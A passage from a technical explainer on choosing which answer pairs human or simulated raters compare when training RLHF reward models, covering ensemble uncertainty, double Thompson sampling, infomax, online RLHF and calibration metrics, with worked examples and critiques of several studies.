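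In this case infomax sends B and C to the rater. With 100 candidates, it chooses among 4,950 pairs. The study's pseudocode computes each probability as one reward divided by the sum of both, which fails when rewards are negative. This example instead uses the logistic form, which matches the study's training loss.

Double Thompson sampling concentrates on answers that might be the best. It extends Thompson sampling, the method from the bandit test described earlier, which dates from 1933 and chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. The double version picks two answers:

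1. Draw a member at random and take the answer with its highest reward.
2. Draw again until a member has a different favourite, and take that answer as the second.
3. If 30 draws produce no different answer, pick the second one at random.

Members 1 and 3 rank A first and member 2 ranks B first, so the method compares A and B. The members disagree widely about C, but none of them ranks it first.

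Boltzmann exploration at a low temperature picks the same pair, but only because A and B have the highest means. If member 1 gave C a reward of 3 instead of 1.5, that member would score C highest. C would still have the lowest mean, at −0.33, so Boltzmann exploration would keep comparing A and B, whereas double Thompson sampling would pick each of the three pairs a third of the time.

The repeated draws in the second step give a minority of members a lot of influence. If nine members out of ten score A highest and one scores B highest, the method compares A and B about 96% of the time.

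#### What the original guarantee covered

Wu and Liu designed the method for a fixed list of options that a system compares repeatedly (*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, 2016). They measured regret, which here depends on how far both options in each comparison fall short of the best one. They proved that with K options, regret over T comparisons grows no faster than K² log T.

Wu and Liu's method could compare an option with itself, which carried no penalty once it had found the winner. It also used confidence bounds to drop options that were unlikely to be the winner. Wu and Liu considered this step essential. In their example, one option beats every other option 50.1% of the time, while a second option narrowly loses to it but always beats the rest. Without the confidence bounds, the method could keep choosing the second option for a long time.

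The 2024 version has no confidence bounds and always compares two different answers, so the proof doesn't apply to it. But the particular trap that Wu and Liu describe can't arise under the Bradley–Terry model, because if the first two options have nearly equal rewards, they must also have nearly the same chance of beating any third option.

### How many comparisons the methods needed

Double Thompson sampling had the highest win rate averaged over five random seeds, and passive sampling had the lowest. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but finished far behind double Thompson sampling. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the methods that used a single reward model, but it also fell well short of double Thompson sampling.

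Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the win rate that passive sampling reached with 30,000. The reduction would be smaller for a lower target win rate, because every method's win rate levelled off, and small gains on a nearly flat curve take many more comparisons. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the advantage could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions, but they describe the curves as inconclusive, and the experiment stopped at about 40,000 comparisons.

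The limited store of data may also have increased the reduction in comparisons needed. A reward model was still training on all the comparisons after 3,000, but after 30,000 it was training on only about the latest tenth. Older comparisons affected it only through the weights it had already learned. Passive sampling might have needed fewer comparisons if the reward model had continued to train on all of them.

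#### Why infomax fell behind

The researchers suggest that infomax uses labels on information that doesn't help find the best answer. In the example, comparing B and C would give the reward model a lot of information about C, but no member scores C highest. The win rate depends only on which of 100 answers ranks first, so better estimates for poor answers help only if they also improve the estimates for good ones. Such improvement is more likely early on, when the reward model has learned little about any answer.

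The study doesn't test this explanation directly, but a later experiment supports part of it. For *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected candidate answers from 30 language models ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Infomax chose a disproportionate number of answers from small, older models. The researchers attribute this to the erratic quality of those answers, which made their rewards hard to predict.

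### A later test that favoured random pairs

Melikidze and colleagues used a similar ensemble, with 20 heads on a frozen reward model of 4 billion parameters. They also pulled each head towards its starting weights, but weakened the pull over time. A large language model rated the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the comparisons from each selection method and tested it on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models.

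| Selection method | Improvement on RewardBench 2 | Mean score of preferred answers | Mean score of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Infomax | 0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.02 as too small to matter. By that standard, infomax did no better than random pairs, and double Thompson sampling did worse. On another set of prompts, double Thompson sampling matched random pairs, with an improvement of 0.219 compared with 0.223. The researchers introduced a reversed version of double Thompson sampling, which pairs an answer that looks best in one random draw with one that looks worst in another.

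Double Thompson sampling found good answers but compared them with other good answers. The researchers argue that such pairs give a weak training signal because the two answers are so similar in quality.

This is compatible with the 2024 result because the experiments measured different things. The 2024 study tested whether a reward model could find the best of 100 answers from one language model, which requires fine distinctions among good answers. Double Thompson sampling collects comparisons between such answers. RewardBench 2 tests a reward model on a fixed set of questions and answers, including whether it can recognise factual errors and unsafe responses. Comparisons between two excellent answers may teach a reward model little about either.

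The two versions of double Thompson sampling also differ in how they draw rewards. In the 2024 study, one ensemble member supplies the rewards for all the candidates in each draw. Melikidze and colleagues instead draw each answer's reward separately, from a range around its mean. If the members' rewards differed only by a constant, every member would rank the same answer first, but separate draws could still put another answer first. A term in Melikidze and colleagues' training loss keeps such constants small, but separate draws also lose other differences that affect several answers together.

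### Checks on the uncertainty estimates

To check whether the ensemble's disagreement was informative, Dwaracherla and colleagues trained the ensemble and a single reward model on 40,000 comparisons each. The two predicted individual choices about equally well, as measured by marginal log-loss, but the ensemble had a much better joint log-loss.

The researchers call this a sanity check, which seems right, since any ensemble whose members disagree usefully should beat a single model on this measure. The study doesn't compare joint log-loss across different kinds of ensemble. The researchers also used joint log-loss to choose the learning rate for both kinds of model, so the comparison wasn't a fully independent test.

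The paper then follows two answers to a single prompt during training. The simulated rater preferred the first answer 57.5% of the time. At some points the ensemble's mean prediction of this probability fell below 50%, wrongly indicating a preference for the second answer. But the upper end of its confidence interval, two standard deviations above the mean, stayed above 50%, so the interval still included a preference for the first answer. After 40,000 comparisons the ensemble's mean prediction was above 50%. The single model trained with Boltzmann exploration ended up predicting a preference for the second answer.

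This case illustrates how uncertainty could help a system recover from an error, but it is weak evidence that this happens often. The researchers compared the two answers that the competing systems had chosen, so the systems were certain to disagree about them. The difference in quality was also small, since a preference of 57.5% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.30. A stronger test would measure how often, across many prompts, the confidence interval contained the rater's true probability.

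Larger ensembles had higher win rates, but the improvement became marginal beyond about ten members. Ten members are enough for choosing comparisons in this task, but this doesn't show that they measure uncertainty accurately, because double Thompson sampling only needs some members to favour different good answers.

### The output scale and the source of the disagreement

For each selection method, Dwaracherla and colleagues tried output scales of 0.1, 1 and 10 and kept the one that performed best. The amount of disagreement between members therefore depended partly on this tuning.

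The three-answer example shows why this matters. As a simplification, suppose a change of scale multiplies each member's distance from the mean reward.

| Distances from the mean | Favourite of member 1 | Favourite of member 2 | Favourite of member 3 | Pair that the method picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as large | A | A | A | A and a random answer |
| Unchanged | A | B | A | A and B |
| Ten times as large | C | B | A | Any pair, with equal probability |

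Double Thompson sampling compares the apparent best answer with a random one if the scale is too small, and becomes passive sampling if the scale is too large. The scale therefore has an effect similar to the temperature in Boltzmann exploration.

The study provides good evidence that the right amount of randomness does not by itself explain double Thompson sampling's success. The researchers tried Boltzmann exploration at eight temperatures from zero to 1,000, as well as a variant that always includes the answer with the highest reward and draws the other at a chosen temperature. Neither came close to double Thompson sampling, so the ensemble's disagreement seems to have been better than independent noise at picking useful comparisons.

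It is less clear that the disagreement had to reflect missing data. One way to test this would be to add a different fixed random function to the single model's rewards at each draw, without training anything to cancel it on familiar answers. Each function would consistently favour some kinds of answer over others, as an ensemble member does, but the amount of variation between functions would not depend on the data. If this worked as well as the ensemble, the tenfold saving would be little evidence of how well the ensemble measures uncertainty.

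Tuning the scale would also cost more with human raters. A simulated rater can label the data for all three values at almost no cost, but a developer using human raters would have to pay for three rounds of data collection or choose a value without testing it. The tenfold saving doesn't include the comparisons used for tuning.

Comparing double Thompson sampling with Boltzmann exploration is a fair test of whether using disagreement between heads works better than using a single reward, because the candidates, the rater and the size of each head were the same. Averaging over ten heads probably doesn't explain the difference, since infomax used the same kind of ensemble and performed much worse.

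The study doesn't show where the useful disagreement came from. The researchers didn't report an ensemble without the pull, so its contribution is unknown, and they didn't compare the pull with bootstrapping or additive priors. The similar design by Melikidze and colleagues leaves the same question open because all of their ensembles also used the pull.

### What a simulated rater leaves out

The simulated rater in the 2024 study was built on Gemini Pro, a much larger model than Gemini Nano. On held-out data, it agreed with people on 75.5% of comparisons about helpfulness and 74.8% about harmlessness. During training, it sampled each choice from the Bradley–Terry model. During testing, the researchers used its exact probabilities instead, which made the win rates less noisy.

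A simulated rater makes it possible to test many selection methods under the same conditions and repeat the whole experiment with new seeds. Doing this with people would require hundreds of thousands of labels. Because the two Gemini models differ in size, the reward model also can't simply copy the rater.

The simulation removes several difficulties of real preference data. Its choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the reward model's main assumption about raters holds. Each choice is also drawn independently, unlike several labels from the same person.

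The same simulated rater provided the training labels and judged the final answers. If it overrates confident-sounding answers, a selection method that learns this preference quickly will get a higher win rate. The experiment can therefore show that a method learns the rater's preferences efficiently, but not that people would like the resulting answers better.

The choice of simulated rater can affect the results. Melikidze and colleagues found that a specialised reward model scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for the language model they used as a judge. Yet in early experiments, the language models they fine-tuned using the reward model's scores as labels became significantly worse.

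When the judge's instructions let it reason before scoring, it was completely certain of every score for both answers on about 88% of prompts, and its agreement with the preferences in an existing dataset fell from 76.7% to 73.5%. In the main experiments, the judge didn't reason, and the answer with the higher average score always won, so repeating a comparison would give the same label. Those experiments therefore can't show whether an ensemble separates missing data from disagreement between raters.

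### Limits of a fixed language model

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, criticise the 2024 study for using double Thompson sampling, a selection method designed for a different goal. The method aims to minimise regret, which depends on the quality of every answer shown. This suits a chatbot that asks its users to compare two answers, because the users have to read both. A company that pays raters can show them poor answers if the comparisons are informative, since only the final system has to be good. The 2024 study measured success by the quality of the final system.

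Double Thompson sampling still performed best of the four methods, but a method designed for paid raters might do better. Liu and colleagues report that choosing the most uncertain comparison was not the best choice in their experiments either. The reversed version of Thompson sampling is another candidate, although its advantage so far comes from a pool of 30 very different language models. When Melikidze and colleagues kept only the 15 largest models, the language models they fine-tuned on the resulting comparisons did substantially worse.

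Liu and colleagues also point out that a fixed language model limits which answers the reward model can learn about. Better selection can find the most useful pair among 100 candidates, but it can't add an answer that the language model almost never generates. If all 100 of Gemini Nano's answers to a prompt contain made-up references, no selection method can show the rater an answer with real ones.

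## Choosing comparisons while the language model is being trained

If the language model never changes, raters only see the kinds of answers it already writes. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari and colleagues removed this limit by updating the language model after every small batch of choices. They needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the result of ordinary RLHF with 200,000 labels. Their reward model also contains additive prior networks, which the 2024 study by Dwaracherla and colleagues did not use.

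### One round of training

The policy was a version of Google's Gemma with about 9 billion parameters, and the study used about 200,000 training prompts. A simulated rater, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices, made all the comparisons. Each round of the full algorithm has five steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the reward model's ensemble evaluates all 120 possible pairs of answers. The rater compares the pair whose predicted preference varies most across members, which is the infomax rule.
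3. The 64 choices update the reward model's backbone and its main head, which has no prior network.
4. With the backbone frozen, the same choices update the trainable part of each ensemble member.
5. The main head scores the policy's answers, and these scores update the policy.

At 64 labels a round, 20,000 labels take about 312 rounds.

An epistemic index from 0 to 100 selects which version of the reward to use. Index 0 gives the main head, and every other index selects one of 100 prior networks and its trainable partner. Each prior has two hidden layers of 256 units, while its partner has two of 1,024 units. The larger size should help the partner cancel the prior on familiar comparisons. Asghari and colleagues say the added parameters are well under 5% of the model, but with the 4,000-number embedding from the earlier example, they would be about 7%.

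All the members train on the same choices with the same loss, so their disagreement comes from the priors and the random starting weights. The linear theory suggests that the lack of bootstrapping will make infomax favour unfamiliar comparisons more than it would with an exact posterior.

The spread affects only which pair the rater sees. The policy learns from the main head alone, so an answer with a high reward gets the same update whether or not the 100 members agree about it. This keeps the priors' random offsets out of the policy's rewards, but it also means the ensemble does not directly protect against overoptimisation.

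### How the policy learns from the rewards

The policy update is a variation on REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that changes the policy's weights in proportion to

signal × gradient of log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes answer y to prompt x. A positive signal makes the answer more likely, and a negative signal makes it less likely. From the 16 answers to a prompt, Asghari and colleagues pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest. They use each pair in both orders.

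They also add a small positive constant, called the affirmative nudge, to every signal. Suppose the signal is the predicted chance that an answer beats its partner, minus one half. If the main head gives the two answers rewards of 2 and 1, the signals are 0.23 and −0.23. A nudge of 0.05 changes them to 0.28 and −0.18, so the update strengthens the better answer more than it weakens the worse one.

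Asghari and colleagues introduced the nudge because performance often collapses during online RLHF. It is not obvious why a constant should help. If answers come at random from the policy, the average effect of a constant signal is proportional to

sum over y of π(y | x) · gradient of log π(y | x) = gradient of the sum of π(y | x) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. But this argument doesn't fully apply, because the update uses four extreme answers out of 16 and takes steps of finite size. A positive signal concentrates probability on answers that the policy has just written, whereas a negative one moves probability to other answers, including some that the reward model has never scored. The nudge may prevent collapse by limiting the second effect.

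### How much the ensemble contributes

The study compared four algorithms:

- Offline RLHF collects all the choices first, then trains the reward model and the policy.
- Periodic RLHF repeats this process at intervals, using answers from the updated policy.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every batch of choices.
- Information-directed exploration is the full algorithm, which adds the ensemble and uses it to choose pairs.

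The study measured success by the win rate of the trained policy's answers against the starting policy's. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a Weekly Salt newsletter that reviewed the study, notes that periodic and online RLHF both improved on the offline version but did not match the full algorithm. Online training therefore accounts for part of the tenfold saving, and the changes that came with the ensemble account for the rest.

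The total reduction in labels is the product of the reduction from online training and the further reduction from the full algorithm. For example, if online RLHF needed 60,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000, online training would reduce the number of labels by a factor of 3.3. The full algorithm would reduce it by a further factor of 3, from 60,000 to 20,000. The relative sizes of the two factors could differ at other win rates, because the curves may not have the same shape.

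Some of the second factor may come from a larger reward head rather than from uncertainty. The first three algorithms use a linear reward head, while the main head in the full algorithm has two hidden layers of 1,024 units. This difference may matter little, because the backbone is trained in every case and can adapt to a simple head. An online run with the larger head and randomly chosen pairs would show how much the head contributes.

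Asghari and colleagues describe the nudge as part of what made online training work in the first place, so it is less likely to explain the second factor.

It is also unclear how much the prior networks contribute. The study didn't test the same ensemble without them or vary their scale. An ensemble that used bootstrapping, or pulled each member towards its starting weights, might have chosen equally useful pairs. The study is good evidence that an ensemble containing priors can guide data collection during RLHF, but it doesn't show that the priors were necessary.

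Infomax did much better in this study than in the 2024 one, where it did far worse than double Thompson sampling. This may be because the policy improves during training and writes fewer poor answers, which gives infomax fewer chances to waste labels on them. The use of the reward model may also matter. In 2024 it was only used to find the best of 100 answers, whereas the 2026 policy update uses answers from both ends of the ranking. The 2026 study did not test double Thompson sampling, so it doesn't show which method is better under these conditions.

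### What the members disagree about before training

Asghari and colleagues give two examples of the response pairs with the highest and lowest variance, computed with the reward model's initial weights. One prompt asks whether a comment about the water content of foods is positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair is "positive" and "Neutral".

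The ensemble had not yet learned from any choices, so its disagreement came from random networks applied to the backbone's embeddings. The embeddings apparently distinguish changes in meaning from changes in wording, and the random networks turn that distinction into disagreement. The disagreement is useful in this example because the pretrained backbone already represents a difference that raters would care about.

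In the second prompt, the question is why the US government issued a 1933 order about gold. The two answers in the low-variance pair have the same content and almost the same wording. The two in the high-variance pair share the same main reason, but one also has a bulleted explanation and the other a quotation from the article. Raters might well prefer one of them, but much of the difference is in presentation.

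The researchers picked these examples because they are simple and extreme, so they don't show how often high variance indicates a difference that matters. The ensemble would still miss any difference that the embedding doesn't capture. The researchers suggest modelling uncertainty deeper in the reward model, which could help if earlier layers contain information that the final embedding loses.

### The projected thousandfold saving

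The measured saving is a little over tenfold, at about 20,000 labels. Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would need only 1 million labels to match offline RLHF with 1 billion. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b).

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted separately for each algorithm. The win rate is 50% when n equals a. Beyond that point, the share of comparisons that the policy loses falls as a power of n, and a larger b makes it fall faster.

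Setting the two win rates equal gives the number of labels that offline RLHF would need to match the full algorithm with n labels:

n_offline = a_offline · (n/a_full)^(b_full/b_offline).

The projected saving therefore depends heavily on the ratio of the two exponents. As the full algorithm's data grows from 20,000 labels to 1 million, a factor of 50, the offline data needed to match it grows from about 200,000 labels to 1 billion, a factor of 5,000. This requires an exponent ratio of ln 5,000 / ln 50, or about 2.2.

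Small changes in the ratio have large effects on the estimated saving. Starting from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels, a ratio of 1.8 would give a saving of about 230-fold at 1 million, and a ratio of 2.5 would give about 3,500-fold. The estimate also requires extending the offline curve to about 5,000 times the amount of data at which the researchers measured the tenfold saving.

The formula also assumes that every win rate approaches 100% as labels accumulate. It does not allow for a lower ceiling, or for a policy that gets worse by exploiting its reward model. The Weekly Salt considers the measured saving solid within the simulation but thinks the trend might not hold with real raters, other prompts or stronger base models. As in the 2024 study, one simulated rater both supplied the labels and judged the results.

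### Training the policy on the chosen pairs

In 2024, Liu and colleagues had already trained a policy alongside an ensemble, with a method called SEA. They started with Pythia language models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters that could summarise Reddit posts. The ensemble had 20 small heads on a frozen 0.4-billion-parameter backbone, and training pulled each head towards its starting weights. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the rater, for up to 50,000 comparisons.

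SEA usually trains the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from labelled pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats

κ·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

as the reward for an answer and minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Here π_ref is the starting policy, and κ is a constant that controls how far the policy moves from it. The comparisons that the rater sees therefore also become the policy's training examples.

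For each prompt, the policy generates 20 summaries. The method selects an ensemble member at random and takes the summary that member scores highest. It pairs this summary with the one whose comparison against it has the highest variance across members. In the earlier example with three answers, members 1 and 3 score A highest, and the method pairs A with B because that comparison varies more than A against C. Member 2 scores B highest, and the method pairs B with C. Over many draws, two thirds of the comparisons are between A and B, and one third are between B and C. The method thus uses Thompson sampling to choose the first answer and infomax to choose the second.

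After the first 1,000 samples, the ensemble also labels about 30% of the policy's training pairs, using a randomly chosen member to pick the better answer. The members' disagreement can therefore affect the policy directly, unlike in the algorithm from Asghari and colleagues. These synthetic labels are never used to train the reward model.

SEA needed between a half and a fifth as many labels as online DPO with randomly chosen pairs. It also outperformed random selection at all three model sizes and with two alternatives to DPO, though the advantage was largest with DPO. Every result is an average over three runs.

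#### Separating selection from policy training

Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of choosing pairs more cleanly than the 2026 study did. In one comparison using the 1-billion-parameter model, two systems each trained a policy and an ensemble, then used the ensemble at test time to pick the best of several answers from the policy. The system that learned from pairs chosen by the ensemble did better than the one that learned from random pairs, and it improved further when the ensemble also supplied some of the labels.

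A third version kept the policy fixed and trained only the ensemble, as in the 2024 study by Dwaracherla and colleagues. Its win rate stopped rising once the reward model had converged, because the fixed policy limited the quality of the available answers. Training the policy and choosing informative pairs therefore contributed separately.

The researchers also tested double Thompson sampling and a version of infomax that uses the variance of the reward difference instead of the variance of the preference probability. SEA's mixed method led to the best final policy, followed by infomax and then double Thompson sampling. But the answers shown during training had the highest average quality with double Thompson sampling and the lowest with infomax.

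Infomax produced a better final policy than double Thompson sampling, the reverse of the result with a fixed language model. Liu and colleagues give the same reason as Melikidze and colleagues, that the two answers double Thompson sampling picks are too similar in quality.

The usual rater always gave the same label to the same pair. When the researchers replaced it with GPT-4o-mini, the learning curves became noisier, but SEA still learned fastest and reached the highest win rate. These results support using disagreement to choose pairs, but they don't show which way of creating disagreement works best, since the ensemble had no additive prior networks.

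### Choosing pairs from a fixed pool of answers

Melikidze and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on selected comparisons, but the answers came from their fixed pool of 30 language models. The policy being trained wrote no new answers, so the experiment tests dataset selection rather than learning in a continuous loop. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset and averaged its improvement across four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality.

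| How the method chooses a pair | Answers judged per prompt | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 |
| Infomax | 2 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.023 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 |
| Best and worst according to the judge | 30 | 0.111 |
| Large and small Qwen models, with the large one preferred | 0 | 0.137 |

The researchers treat differences of at least 0.008 as significant, so infomax and double Thompson sampling were clearly worse than random pairs. The two most successful methods that used the ensemble, double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, were designed to choose pairs with large differences in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality between its two answers.

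DeltaUCB gives each answer a range, such as its mean reward plus or minus one standard deviation. In the three-answer example, these ranges are about 1.2 to 2.1 for A, 0.9 to 1.8 for B, and −2.5 to 0.8 for C. The largest possible gap is between the top of A's range and the bottom of C's, so DeltaUCB compares A and C. The gap can be large because a range is wide or because the means are far apart.

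Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons from either method did better than policies trained on 60,000 random ones. This is a larger reduction in labels than SEA achieved, but it is weaker evidence for the value of uncertainty, because two methods that don't use an ensemble's spread gave similar results. Having the judge rate all 30 answers and taking the best and worst worked almost as well, and pairing a large Qwen model with a small one worked slightly better.

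Much of the gain therefore seems to come from wide differences in quality. The ensemble may help mainly by finding such differences without a judge having to rate every answer. A useful control would be to pair the answers with the highest and lowest mean reward and ignore the spread. None of the nine methods compared does this.

The Qwen pairing needs no labels, but it is less versatile. A reward model trained on its pairs improved by only 0.100 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. The pairing also did much worse with two alternatives to DPO. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since every comparison involves the same two models.

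The benefits for reward modelling are less certain than those for fine-tuning. In the main comparison, double reversed Thompson sampling improved the RewardBench 2 score by 0.312, but its average over five random seeds was 0.277, almost the same as for random pairs. For fine-tuning, the average was 0.114, still far above the 0.046 for random pairs.

The poor result for infomax does not necessarily contradict the 2026 study by Asghari and colleagues, because the two systems use the selected pairs differently. In DPO, an uncertain comparison between two similar answers becomes a training example for the policy, and it can be a poor one even if it would teach a reward model a lot. In the system from Asghari and colleagues, such a comparison trains only the reward model, which then scores 16 answers and gives the policy update wide gaps between scores.

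### Exploring without an ensemble

Some methods encourage a policy to try new answers without estimating the reward model's uncertainty. They usually add an exploration bonus, a term in the training objective that favours answers the policy has rarely tried. This avoids training an ensemble, but the bonus has to be compatible with the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

With a KL penalty of strength κ, the policy that maximises the reward gives each answer a probability proportional to

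π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/κ).

A bonus of 2 with κ = 1 multiplies an answer's odds by about 7.4. If the starting policy writes the answer once in a million attempts, the new policy will write it only about seven times in a million. The bonus may do little to produce answers that are currently very rare, even informative ones.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that earlier bonuses can fail to encourage exploration of uncertain answers under the KL penalty and a broader family of penalties. It gives a condition on a bonus's derivatives under which the bonus steers the policy towards such answers without a direct estimate of uncertainty. The method therefore adds less computation than an ensemble, but it provides no separate measure of uncertainty, such as the spread of an ensemble's predictions, that a developer could compare with the reward model's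 errors.

Another difficulty is that choices carry little information when one answer is much better than the other. The factor p(1 − p) introduced earlier, where p is the first answer's chance of winning, is 0.25 for equal rewards, about 0.0066 for a reward difference of 5, and about 0.000045 for a difference of 10. For large reward differences R, it falls roughly as exp(−R).

According to *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration*, the number of comparisons that earlier online methods need can grow exponentially with the range of rewards. The paper introduces an algorithm, SE-POPO, for which this number grows only polynomially. The difference matters most for questions with objectively correct answers, where nearly every rater will choose the same answer. In the paper's experiments, SE-POPO also needed less data than other methods, both with and without active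 exploration.

Liu and colleagues directly compared SEA, which uses an ensemble, with XPO, which explores by adding an optimism term to the DPO loss. XPO did slightly better than choosing pairs at random with the 1-billion-parameter model, but worse with the two larger models. SEA did better than both at every size. When GPT-4o-mini was the rater, XPO eventually beat random pairs but still trailed SEA. SEA also uses its ensemble to create extra labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of measuring uncertainty.

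## Checking the spread against held-out preferences

The spread can help choose comparisons even if it measures the reward model's errors badly. A more direct test compares the spread with the model's error on held-out comparisons, but one human choice isn't enough to measure that error. If a model predicts that 70% of raters will pick the first answer and one rater picks the second, the prediction may still be exactly right.

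### Spread and error in summarisation

Gleave and Irving avoided this by replacing the raters with a reward model, the oracle, trained on a full set of human comparisons between summaries. They then drew artificial choices from the oracle's probabilities and trained ensembles on part of the data. The oracle's probabilities are correct by construction, so the error on each comparison is the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's.

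The main training set had almost 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and the pretrained models had between 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between spread and error, which is 1 if both put the comparisons in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. Bootstrapping seemed to help a little, but the difference was not statistically significant.

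The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities matched how often it was right. An ensemble's average can therefore be well calibrated even when its spread is a poor predictor of individual errors.

A correlation of 0.36 is hard to judge, because even a perfect uncertainty estimate would score less than 1. Suppose each error is a random draw from a normal distribution whose standard deviation s equals the reported spread. A comparison with a large s can still have a small error by luck. If log s is itself normally distributed, with standard deviation τ across comparisons, the correlation between the logarithms of the variance and the squared error is

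2τ / √(4τ² + π²/2).

With τ = 0.5, about two thirds of the spreads are within a factor of 1.65 of the typical one, and the correlation is only 0.41. With τ = 1, the correlation is 0.67. The rank correlation would be somewhat higher in both cases. The measured 0.36 could therefore mean that the spread was a poor estimate of uncertainty, or that the true uncertainty varied little between comparisons. Grouping comparisons by spread and checking each group's mean squared error against its mean variance would help separate these explanations, because averaging within a group reduces the random variation in individual errors.

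Gleave and Irving also tested active learning with real human labels. The system repeatedly considered 16 existing comparisons and labelled the one that seemed most informative, up to a total of 4,096. Choosing by the ensemble's variance, by Thompson sampling or by a single model's lack of confidence did not significantly beat random choice. Gleave and Irving blamed the poor uncertainty estimates, which they traced to the shared pretrained base. They suggested pretraining several smaller models, or using hypermodels to imitate ensembles with thousands of members.

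Later results make the shared base a less convincing explanation for the active learning failure. The heads used by Dwaracherla and colleagues shared a frozen backbone, yet their disagreement cut the number of labels needed about tenfold and improved joint log-loss. The BERT epinet from Osband and colleagues also saved labels. The range of pairs to choose from may matter more. Dwaracherla and colleagues' 2024 system picked from 4,950 pairs of new answers per prompt, whereas Gleave and Irving's picked from 16 existing pairs. Gleave and Irving had warned that a fixed pool could understate the benefit of active learning. Neither later result shows how closely a reward model's spread follows its error on individual comparisons, so the earlier finding of a weak correlation still stands.

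### Four methods on one benchmark

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to attach uncertainty to a reward model:

- Twenty small heads share a frozen backbone, and training pulls each one towards its starting weights.
- Eight sets of low-rank adapters, each with a linear head, produce separate embeddings and rewards.
- Dropout switches off random parts of the final embedding in a language model trained with DPO, which gives 20 versions of its implicit reward.
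- A Bayesian linear head computes its uncertainty from a formula, without an ensemble.

The researchers used Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters as backbones. They also used Skywork reward models, which are Qwen 3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They tried the adapters and dropout only on backbones of up to 4 billion parameters. The three training sets contained about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The researchers tested the results on RewardBench, which covers chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning.

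Each method gives a response a mean reward r and an uncertainty u, and the interval runs from r − βu to r + βu. The researchers set the multiplier β, which is not the prior scale. Suppose two responses have mean rewards of 2 and 1, both uncertainties are 0.2, and β is 2. The intervals are 1.6 to 2.4 and 0.6 to 1.4. The largest plausible reward difference is 1.8 and the smallest is 0.2, so the probability that raters prefer the first response is between 55% and 86%. The intervals don't overlap, so *RewardUQ* counts the prediction as confident. If both uncertainties were 0.3, the intervals would overlap.

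Each interval covers a single reward, so offsets that don't affect the preference can still make the intervals overlap. The loss term that pulls rewards towards zero limits this problem for the ensembles.

### How the two scores treat wide and narrow intervals

The ranking score gives credit for confident predictions that are right and subtracts a penalty for confident predictions that are wrong:

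score = CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw).

Here w is the share of all predictions that are right, CT is the share that are confident and right, and CF is the share that are confident and wrong. The researchers set α to 0.2. The table shows three versions of a reward model that is right on 80% of comparisons.

| Intervals | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
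| Moderate width | 40% | 4% | 0.37 |
| Zero width | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Extremely wide | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Very wide intervals score badly, as they should, but zero-width intervals score better than moderate ones, even though the moderate ones contain useful information. With moderate intervals, 9% of the confident predictions are wrong, compared with 29% of the uncertain ones. At this accuracy, marking predictions as uncertain raises the score only if more than 30% of them are wrong.

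The score rises with accuracy even when the intervals contain no information. With zero-width intervals, it is 0.40 for a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.62 for one that is right 90% of the time. A better ranking score is therefore weak evidence of better uncertainty estimates unless the models being compared are equally accurate.

The other measure, the bound calibration error, checks whether the upper bounds are high enough. It sorts comparisons into bins by their upper bound and compares the average bound in each bin with how often raters preferred the first response. Suppose a bin holds 10% of the comparisons, its average upper bound is 0.70, and raters preferred the first response 76% of the time. The bound is 0.06 too low, so the bin adds 10% of 0.06, or 0.006, to the error. A bin whose bound is too high adds nothing. The test set includes each pair in both orders, so checking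 the upper bounds also checks the lower ones.

Extremely wide intervals pass this test perfectly, because an upper bound of 1 is never too low. Zero-width intervals can also pass. Their upper bound is the prediction itself, so the bound error is exactly half the ordinary calibration error, which counts mistakes in both directions. When tuning each method, the researchers rejected settings with an ordinary error above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01. A reward model with zero-width intervals and an ordinary error of 0.018 would meet both limits, because its bound error would be 0.009.

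Together, the two measures rule out intervals that are always very wide, but an accurate, well-calibrated model could do well on both without an uncertainty estimate.

### What the comparison found

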